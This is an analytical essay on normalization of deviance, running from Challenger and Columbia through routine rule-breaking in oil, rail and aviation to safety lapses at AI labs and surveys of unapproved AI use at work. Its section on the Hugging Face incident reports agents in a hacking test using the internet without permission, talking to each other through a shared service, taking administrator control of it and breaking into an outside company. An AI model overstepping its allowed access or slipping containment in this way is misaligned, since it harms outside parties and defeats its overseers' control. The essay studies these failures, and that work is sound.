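Deadlines still matter in her account, but much of their effect came years earlier. NASA had won funding from Congress by promising frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves. After the fourth flight it declared the shuttle operational, which ended developmental testing. As long as engineers had numbers showing that the joint was safe, they could not interrupt the schedule to find out why it behaved as it did. By the time anyone had to decide whether to launch in the cold, the schedule had already limited the available evidence. It also came up on the night of the decision, because a 53°F limit would have applied to every later launch. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

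The two accounts call for different remedies. A calculating manager would respond to a higher penalty or a greater chance of getting caught. Someone who believes a practice is acceptable is less likely to respond, because they expect almost no guilt or punishment, and both of those terms in the earlier inequality are therefore close to zero.

After Challenger, the commission's recommendations led NASA to fix the technology, replace the managers held responsible and tighten its decision rules. In February 2003 it lost Columbia, whose wing had been hit by insulating foam from the fuel tank. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. After a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem that allowed one more launch, then postponed it to allow another, which was Columbia's final flight.

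The Board's report describes the same sequence as Vaughan's account of Challenger. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan lists the relevant chapter among her own publications.

### Routine violations in oil, rail and aviation

NASA's engineers and managers accepted damaged hardware through official reviews, so by Vaughan's account they were granting authorised exemptions. An engineer who ships unreviewed code, by contrast, breaks a rule that nobody has waived. Researchers call both "normalization of deviance", but the evidence on unauthorised rule-breaking comes mostly from studies of ordinary work.

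*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) reports that 43.7% of the workers in a 1990s study of North Sea oil platforms had recently broken rules. Another 33.8% had not, but their answers suggested they would have little trouble doing so. Only 22.5% had kept to the rules and disliked breaking them. All these figures rest on self-reports, and the 33.8% is less reliable because the researchers inferred that group's readiness to break rules from its attitudes.

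Hudson and colleagues use the term "routine violations" for habitual breaches that a whole work group accepts. They found that workers' opinions of their procedures were a poor guide to whether the procedures caused problems. One reason, they suggest, is that people who routinely ignore a procedure no longer feel they are breaking a rule.

Hudson and colleagues also ran the North Sea test that James Reason reports. The four factors that best predicted violations were expecting to have to bend the rules, confidence in one's own skill, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning. Together they explained 62% of the variation in violations. Supervision and punishment explained only 20% on their own, and adding them to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. Hudson and colleagues think the platforms already had adequate supervision, so the result doesn't show that workers would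 behave as well without it. They advise asking people what they expect to have to do rather than what they intend to do, because almost everyone intends to follow the rules. A lab could ask its engineers a month before a release which reviews they expect to skip.

The motives look similar in other industries. The psychologist Rebecca Lawton surveyed British railway shunters, who mostly saw their violations as well-meant attempts to get the job done. University of Texas researchers audited airline flights and found that more than half of the crews' departures from procedure were intentional.

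Train drivers can also get used to warnings. Sedlar and colleagues describe Australian research in which drivers on some journeys passed one caution signal after another without reaching a clear one. Drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted the signals so that trains could run faster. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms could weaken in the same way if most alarms are false.

Once a shortcut is routine, newcomers learn it as part of the job. Sedlar and colleagues cite hospitals where experienced staff teach shortcuts to new staff. A newcomer who takes a shortcut without ever having heard of the original rule is making an error, even though the colleague who taught it was knowingly breaking a rule. *When good workers ignore the rules* adds that routine rule-breaking becomes more normal when colleagues don't correct one another.

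A routine violation can be safe for years because other people are still following their rules. Hudson and colleagues argue that violators nearly always assume others are complying, and that disaster comes when a violation coincides with someone else's error. Suppose an engineer ships a filter change unreviewed because she expects the release test to catch any fault, but the testers have shortened the test because they assume someone reviewed every change. Either shortcut might do no harm alone, and months without trouble would make both teams more confident.

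### The argument that AI labs are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that four mechanisms behind past disasters are now present at frontier AI labs. The paper argues by analogy with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It does not study decisions inside any lab.

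*Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. Barkett and colleagues argue that at labs this pressure comes from commercial competition and from rivalry between the United States and China. The competition is clear, but they mostly cite general writing about AI races for the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted. Such writing can't show whether people who urge caution in a lab's release meeting have to prove their case.

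*False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Every model that a lab releases without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which goes a little too far. Past success is evidence, but it is weak evidence about rare events. If each shuttle flight had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be

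0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

so NASA's record before Challenger was quite compatible with losing one shuttle in every fifty flights. Even a 12% risk would have produced such a record about one time in twenty. The record also says less about a flight in new conditions, such as unusual cold, or about a model more capable than its predecessors. Counting small accidents may not help much either. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that industries whose safety figures have levelled off are still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

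*Structural secrecy* is the loss of safety information through division of labour and long reporting lines, without anyone deliberately hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators handled small anomalies informally and did not report them, so people with the authority to act never learned of them. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in labs whose safety researchers, product teams and leaders work apart, and they cite researchers who publicly resigned over safety. But leaders may have heard those researchers' concerns and overruled them, which would not be a failure of communication.

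The *erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators come to trust the companies they are supposed to check. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. AI labs similarly write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety tests. But "erosion" may be the wrong word for AI labs, because they never had a strong outside regulator and the law has recently begun to back some of their safety requirements.

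Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. Resignations and revised safety policies could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. It is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all, whereas an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring. They also acknowledge that people in AI safety are more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during testing, but that was a visible failure, so it can't have reassured anyone as an uneventful success does.

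### Whether more rules would help

Barkett and colleagues also claim that normalization works "through rule-following rather than rule-breaking", so adding rules is unlikely to be enough. This fits Challenger well. A House of Representatives committee found that NASA's flight readiness reviews had worked exactly as designed. The reviews were meant to turn known problems into acceptable risks, so another such review would probably have approved the launch too. But the claim fits poorly with Three Mile Island, where the operators' workarounds had departed from formal procedure, and it conflicts with the paper's own definition of normalization, which begins with a practice that violates safety norms.

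New rules can also lead to more violations where staff already break the old ones. James Reason explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that companies tend to respond to an accident by banning the actions that contributed to it. Each accident leaves fewer permitted actions, but the job still requires as many as before, so eventually people can't do it without breaking a rule. Hudson and colleagues likewise observe that changes made after incidents almost always complicate the procedures. According to Sedlar and colleagues, a new safeguard can even encourage shortcuts if it makes people feel that the older precautions no longer matter.

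Yet several of Barkett and colleagues' own proposals are rules. They want managers to answer safety objections in writing, and labs to produce positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. Such rules differ from an extra form or review because they specify who has to prove what. Their wording would matter, as NASA's experience shows. NASA already required numerical evidence for engineering recommendations, and on the night before the launch its managers applied that requirement to engineers who wanted to wait. A rule against launching when data were missing would have favoured the engineers.

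### Telling drift from learning

Almost every company has deadlines, past successes and departments that don't talk to each other enough, yet most never have a disaster. So anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find these features, whether or not they caused it. The Columbia Board made a related point about the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette. A person playing that game knows the next shot may kill, but NASA's staff did not see their launches that way.

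Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. To show that drift is widespread, they cite Sedlar and colleagues' review of 33 papers as consistent evidence from every industry examined. But the reviewers found those papers by searching for phrases such as "normalization of deviance", so the papers were bound to describe it. Most were conceptual or based on accident reports and case studies, and 21 of the 33 used second-hand data. One person coded the papers, nobody graded their quality, and the reviewers call their own model "preliminary and untested". Research on successful organisations would help, but Fisher and Chung (2025), in *The eyes and ears of the railway*, note that much earlier work has focused on failures of safety culture.

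The North Sea figures avoid part of this problem because the researchers didn't choose the platforms for having had a disaster. The figures suggest that routine rule-breaking is common. But if it is common and disasters are rare, finding it at a lab reveals little about how close that lab is to a disaster.

Schedule pressure and past success evidently didn't make every problem acceptable at NASA. The Board notes that the agency stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts in a strut assembly. NASA was under schedule pressure then too, but these faults could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle, whereas eroded seals and loose foam seemed minor. A lab may therefore be less likely to start tolerating an alarming test result than small unreviewed changes that seem to have a backup.

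Relaxing a rule can also be sensible if experience shows it was too strict. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether labs' policy revisions follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to drift. The comparison is worth trying, but safety findings and competitors' releases are both so frequent that many revisions will come soon after both. A company under pressure can also usually find a safety reason for a change it wanted anyway.

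The history of individual exceptions may show more clearly whether people are learning. If they are, they should be able to say in advance what result would end an exception, and end it if that result occurs. They should sometimes tighten a rule as well as relax it. NASA's engineers had an explanation for each round of damage, but according to the Board, they understood what was happening and never why it happened. The limit on acceptable damage kept rising to include the latest round.

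Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval after a round ran late, which could be either learning or drift. The company gave a good reason for the change, but only after the deadline had passed. If another round ran late and the company extended the interval again, drift would become the more likely explanation.

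## Documented cases inside AI labs

Few of the publicly known cases of rule-breaking at AI labs are clearly circumvention once they are sorted by who departed from the rule and with what authority. An engineer who bypasses a review has less authority than an executive who overrules an objection, and a researcher with permission to switch off a filter has broken no rule. Reporters often describe all of these as cutting corners on safety. The public learned of the cases from company statements, leaked emails and former employees, and none of the surveys about excuses included staff at AI labs.

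### The changes to Grok's prompt

The clearest case happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot, Grok, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI already required code review for prompt changes, and it said that whoever made this one had circumvented the review.

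It is less clear whether this violation was non-malicious, because xAI, which published the only investigation, did not name the person or give a motive. The person may have believed that Grok was hiding an important truth, which would be an appeal to higher loyalties, or may have wanted to embarrass the company. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, and some commentators suspected that he had ordered the change, though no public evidence supports this. If he had, it would have been an override by the company's owner, not an "unauthorised" change.

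In an earlier case, in February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, said on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

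The employee's reported wish to help fits a non-malicious violation, although that explanation came from a manager, not the employee. The employee also may not have broken a rule. Babuschkin implied that staff should ask first but did not mention a required review. If xAI had only an unwritten expectation, a newcomer could easily have missed it, which would make the change an error rather than a violation.

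xAI reversed the February change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin had treated it as one person's mistake, and less than three months later another unapproved change to the prompt reached the public. In May the company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. In the earlier inequality, publication and monitoring raise the perceived chance of getting caught. A technical block takes away the choice, so it works even on someone with an excellent excuse.

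A control that blocks unauthorised changes can't stop a bad change that has approval. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts after an update that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI apologised and removed the instructions. It did not describe that update as unauthorised.

### Disputed approvals at OpenAI and Microsoft

Nobody claimed to have had permission for the two unreviewed Grok changes. In some older disputes at OpenAI, people disagree about whether permission existed.

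OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without the board's approval. He had heard this from others. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

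Microsoft has conceded that the approval was missing, but the reason is still unknown. If the people running the tests knew they needed approval, they circumvented the rule. They may instead have thought the requirement applied to launches and not to small trials, which would make it an error or a gap in the rule. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it learned of the tests. This is only his account, but if he is right, the next team had some reason to think approval was optional.

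Other allegations concern OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Keach Hagey reports in the 2025 book *The Optimist* that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety board review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

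If these accounts are accurate, Altman claimed approvals and exemptions that only other people could grant. This would be harder to detect than a skipped review, because staff who believe such a claim also think they are complying. But the accounts come largely from people involved in Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and a misunderstanding could explain either of them. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for OpenAI and concluded that the removal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

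### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the team had completed them, but not in the best way.

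The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to its sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do dangerous things.

This was probably not circumvention, since by every account the staff ran the required tests. A rule that requires a test without specifying how thorough it must be allows a company to comply in a hurry. Even the persuasion result may not have breached the policy, because the assessment OpenAI published in August 2024 rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion, and the policy at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. The evidence of deadline pressure is strong, because the team member who defended the tests also complained about how they were done. The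 claim that the rush let a serious danger through is only an allegation.

The time for testing seems to have shrunk further since then. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had six months to examine GPT-4 now had days for newer models. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may well be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone whether the tests are worse.

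The best evidence of an override at OpenAI is the company's own account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and trial users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their angry or impulsive ideas, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that launching had been the wrong call. Testers' impressions could not block a release at the time, so whoever approved the update broke no rule. OpenAI then decided that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when the formal results looked good, so the same decision might now be a violation.

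### Safeguards switched off with permission

Labs often run their own models without the safeguards that apply to customers. When OpenAI tests how well a model can hack, it turns off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because a model that refused would look less capable than it is. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI said the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models also lacked the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

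Staff who run such tests are using an authorised exemption. Some exemptions are part of the rule itself. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan, for example, requires filters against dangerous uses but allows some users to access models without them.

An exemption can still be careless. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to contain models running without their usual safeguards. After the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the test. Another safeguard that it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had good reasons to leave out the filters that block hacking, but its need to leave out a system that checks for actions outside the task is less obvious. Such a system could have stopped a model from attacking outsiders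 while still letting the test show how well the model could hack the intended target.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told journalists that running models with safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, according to Gioino, but he did not point to a specific case. OpenAI's experiments make his suggestion more plausible, though the company ran them afterwards and calls some of them preliminary.

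Exemptions can also spread to people not meant to have them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the logging of blocked material. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting also applied to the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them screened them too weakly to stop even a fairly unskilled attacker.

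Leaving the filters off for contractors appears from the published evidence to have been an error, because nobody is known to have realised they were off. Anthropic searched the transcripts with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company's February risk report had not considered these platforms. A lab that grants an exemption therefore needs to check who is using it as well as who is allowed to.

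### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May. OpenAI published these dates in a technical report that August.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent (a model that works through a task on its own) exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service. The team also saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with this information.

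On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found agents using a shared service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days, they closed the weaknesses they had found and brought a rebuilt version online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered.

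OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and began shutting down the test. It did not discover until 20 July that its own models were probably responsible for the attack. It informed Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July.

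None of these staff decisions is clearly circumvention. The agents had gone where they were not allowed, but staff circumvented a rule only if they knew of one that required them to report this or stop the test. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a test, which suggests that the earlier rules were missing or vague. The advice on 27 June looks like a judgement that the on-call staff were entitled to make. OpenAI does not identify who decided to resume on 7 July.

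OpenAI doesn't explain in its account why the June alarm seemed tolerable, but the purpose of the test may have contributed. If a model is supposed to be hacking, signs of hacking can look like signs that the test is working. OpenAI also wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. In July, responders fixed the weaknesses in the service, much as NASA's engineers had traced seal damage to a piece of lint and removed it. Nobody seems to have asked whether agents that had got around one set of controls would try to get around the next.

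Information also seems to have been lost within the company. The responders on 27 June had connected the alarm to the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the response did not know the board existed. The team that had seen it in May worked at the same company. This is better evidence of what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy than the public resignations they cite, because OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders did not know.

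Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. But readers now see those signals in a list that leaves out every harmless alarm, which makes it easy to judge the on-call staff unfairly. OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms staff dealt with that month. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if there had been two hundred and all of them had been harmless, but a much worse one if this was the only alarm of its kind.

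#### The employees' emails

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) provides more direct evidence of deadline pressure. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. In the longer version that Business Standard (2026) carried under the same title, the employees said no additional security protocols followed.

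If the emails are as reported, the executives heard a safety objection and overrode it. They may have had every right to do so, and the article does not identify a rule that they broke. Their reason resembles the defence of necessity, because they presented the release date as something nobody in the conversation could change. But executives usually can change a release date. The claim that a deadline leaves no choice is much more convincing from an engineer, for whom it may be nearly true, than from the person who set the deadline.

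The newspaper saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on two anonymous sources. No public evidence shows that the executives knew what the internal team had seen in May, or that the employees had warned about this test.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for employees to raise concerns, but needs to improve faster. Employees told the newspaper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. This does not establish which executives answered the emails.

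The article also describes outside researchers who found security flaws at OpenAI and said the company initially disregarded them. OpenAI says it acts promptly on such reports. If the researchers are right, the company was slow to heed warnings from outsiders as well as from its own staff.

#### Whether OpenAI's policy required a pause

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports a more serious accusation from some outside experts, that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development. If staff knew this and continued development, they circumvented one of the company's most important rules.

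But staff can apply a rule of this kind only after judging what a model can do. The hacking tests were one way to judge this, so before July the staff may not have known that the model had reached the threshold. After 20 July they had much stronger evidence, and OpenAI stopped training the main model five days later. The experts' accusation is therefore strongest for those five days, unless internal documents show that someone had concluded earlier that the model had reached the threshold.

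Independent investigators have not settled these questions. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This period covers most of what the models did to Hugging Face, but leaves out the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June and the response to the crash. The public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions, and the company says it is still reviewing them.

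### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's public record includes one fairly clear case of circumvention. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems, then used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks and, for about two weeks, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters against biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and ended it within 90 minutes. The contractors were insiders because they had authorised access to some systems, and they presumably knew they should not have the key. Their motive is not public, but they may have wanted a powerful model for their own projects rather than for their assigned work.

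Anthropic's 2024 list of its own shortfalls, which included a late round of evaluations, is milder than its other disclosure. The most prominent criticism from a former employee has been about the company's priorities.

Jacob Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. He thinks the two companies care more about beating each other and their competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies work by the motto "Move fast, break things, fix them later" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*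 (Chen, 2026) lists Kokotajlo and Alex Turner as the former employees due to testify.

These statements are evidence of production pressure from people who worked under it. They are weak evidence of circumvention because they describe company culture in general terms, without identifying a particular rule that anyone broke. Anthropic's response was equally general. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. Coxon and Anthropic could both be right, since a company can follow all its rules and still move too fast for someone who thinks the rules are too weak.

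The closest comparable case at Google DeepMind is a dispute over a public commitment. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at an international summit in Seoul. Google had called the first release experimental, and maintained that it was meeting its commitments. In effect, the label was an exemption Google gave itself. The model was already widely available, so whether Google broke the commitment depends on whether it made an exception for experimental releases. The company made this decision, and there is no sign that an employee circumvented it.

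The best-known case at Meta concerns a bad rule. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's internal standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them. A worker who refused to apply those passages would have been right to break the rule, as the divers on Piper Alpha were.

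Axios reports that Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures concern the models' behavior and don't show that any employee ignored a rule.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to count these cases and conclude that circumvention is rare at labs, or that one company is worse than another. But the number of public cases depends on much more than how often people break rules:

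public cases = occasions × share broken × share detected × share published

A lab with fewer public cases can have more violations. Suppose two labs each have 10,000 occasions a year on which a safety rule applies. At the first, staff break the rule 2% of the time. The lab detects half of these 200 breaches, and 10% of those detected become public, which makes 10 public cases. At the second, staff break the rule 10% of the time. The lab detects only 10% of these 1,000 breaches, and 1% of those detected become public, which makes one public case. These numbers are invented, and no lab has published the real ones.

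Detection depends heavily on what outsiders can see. Users found the February change to Grok because they could ask the chatbot for its instructions, and the May change showed up in thousands of public replies. Users would have had no sign of an unreviewed change to an internal filter. The Hugging Face incident became public after another company reported an attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the advice of 27 June might never have become public.

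The known cases depend on what companies and their staff choose to reveal. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking labs by their known failures would therefore penalize the lab that looks hardest for them. Anthropic's latest risk report also fully redacts one incident, although a Claude model that the company used to review the draft rated that incident among the most informative about how its models behave. The company also thinks it is now more likely that similar problems exist without its knowledge.

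The cases are also hard to count. The Hugging Face incident could count as one case, or as several if the emails, the May sighting, the June advice and the July resumption each count separately. It could also count as none, since nobody has shown that a staff member broke a rule.

An auditor could estimate how often at least some rules are broken by checking randomly chosen changes instead of waiting for scandals. If an auditor checked 300 randomly chosen changes to a lab's safety filters and all had been reviewed, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such changes had skipped review. A lab that skipped 1% of its reviews would pass this check only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor would still have to find out whether the reviewers had read the changes they approved.

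## Workers using AI tools their employer has not approved

No AI lab has published how often its staff break safety rules, but survey companies have asked tens of thousands of ordinary workers whether they use AI tools their employer has not approved. In one survey, 27% of government professionals used unapproved AI tools. In another, 66% of office professionals had used tools they believed were forbidden. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a random sample of a thousand people usually comes within about three percentage points of the true figure. The survey companies asked different people different questions, and most of their sponsors sell products meant to address unapproved AI use.

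### How many workers do it

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Its results about work come from the roughly 32,000 who had jobs. Of the employees who use AI, 44% had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, whose services include advising companies on AI, paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently.

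The other sponsors have more to gain from an alarming result. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to stop data leaving a company, commissioned a survey of 2,000 British and American employees and found that 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved. Eight weeks before publishing the full results, the company cited the same 49% when it announced a new product that detects shadow AI (BlackFog, 2025). PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, paid for the survey of 1,250 office professionals that produced the 66% figure. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents the results on PagerDuty's website and advises executives to move staff onto platforms with built-in governance.

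*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports Thomson Reuters' shadow AI figures of 27% for government professionals and 34% for professionals in all industries. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, accountants and public agencies, and the page invites readers to contact its "solutions experts". *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that 59% of the more than 1,000 American employees surveyed by the news site Cybernews used shadow AI. The survey's press release quoted a product manager at nexos.ai, which sells companies managed access to AI models.

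| Source | Who answered | What the figure includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Government professionals | Using AI tools the organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
| Butler | Professionals in all industries | The same | 34% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who use AI | Ever using AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% |
| BlackFog | Staff of British and American companies with over 500 employees | Using AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
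| Journal of Accountancy, on Cybernews | American employees | Using AI tools the company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Janke | Office staff outside IT, in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Ever using AI tools they believed company policy did not permit | 66% |

Using an unapproved tool often breaks no rule. In the Cybernews survey, only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI. Another 23% said it had no official policy, 16% didn't know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged shadow AI. Many of the 59% were therefore probably not circumventing any rule. By contrast, the question that Gillespie and colleagues asked includes people who broke a rule without using shadow AI, by putting forbidden data into an approved tool.

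PagerDuty's question is the closest of these to circumvention, since it is about tools that people believed were barred. A stricter question should produce a lower figure, but this one produced the highest, 66%. The sample may be part of the reason, because large companies are more likely to have a policy to break, and 86% of these respondents thought theirs did. A more likely reason is that some respondents said yes to things they had not done. Of the people who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. Combined with the 66%, this would mean that nearly a third of office staff at large companies (0.66 × 0.48 ≈ 0.32) have been in formal trouble over AI, which is hard to believe. Janke also describes the 66% as a share of all office professionals in one place and as a share of those who have used AI in another.

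The share of workers who say they knowingly break AI policies can depend as much on which workers are counted as on the question asked. Neon Cyber, which sells browser security, surveyed 227 American knowledge workers who use AI. *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* (Monsanto, 2026) reports that 48.3% of these workers admitted knowingly breaching an AI policy. But according to Telecom Reseller's *Survey* (2026), those who admitted it were nearly half of the 63% who had a clear policy and understood it, which would make them only about 30% of the sample.

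The 44% of AI users in the Melbourne study who broke policy includes everyone who did not answer "never". Excluding the 13% who answered "rarely" leaves 31% who broke policy at least sometimes. The same exclusion lowers the share who had avoided revealing their use from 61% to 42%. These are shares of AI users, and 27% of employees never use AI at work, so the 44% comes to roughly a third of all employees and the 31% to under a quarter.

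Gillespie and colleagues found that rule-breaking was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where there was no policy (33%). They suggest that bans may not work. But part of this difference comes from the question itself, because employees without an AI policy have fewer rules to break. Organisations may also have introduced bans because their staff were already misusing AI.

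All these figures depend on people admitting to unapproved use, so they could also be too low. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian infrastructure operators, and 26 of the organisations reported shadow AI. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant guessed that 80 or 90% of people used such tools, but a manager who sees a few colleagues with a chatbot open may overestimate how many others do the same.

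A reasonable guess from this evidence is that between a third and a half of office workers who use AI have at some point used it without approval or against policy. Perhaps three in ten have knowingly broken a rule. The second estimate is less certain because few surveys established both that a rule existed and that the worker knew about it.

### What network records add

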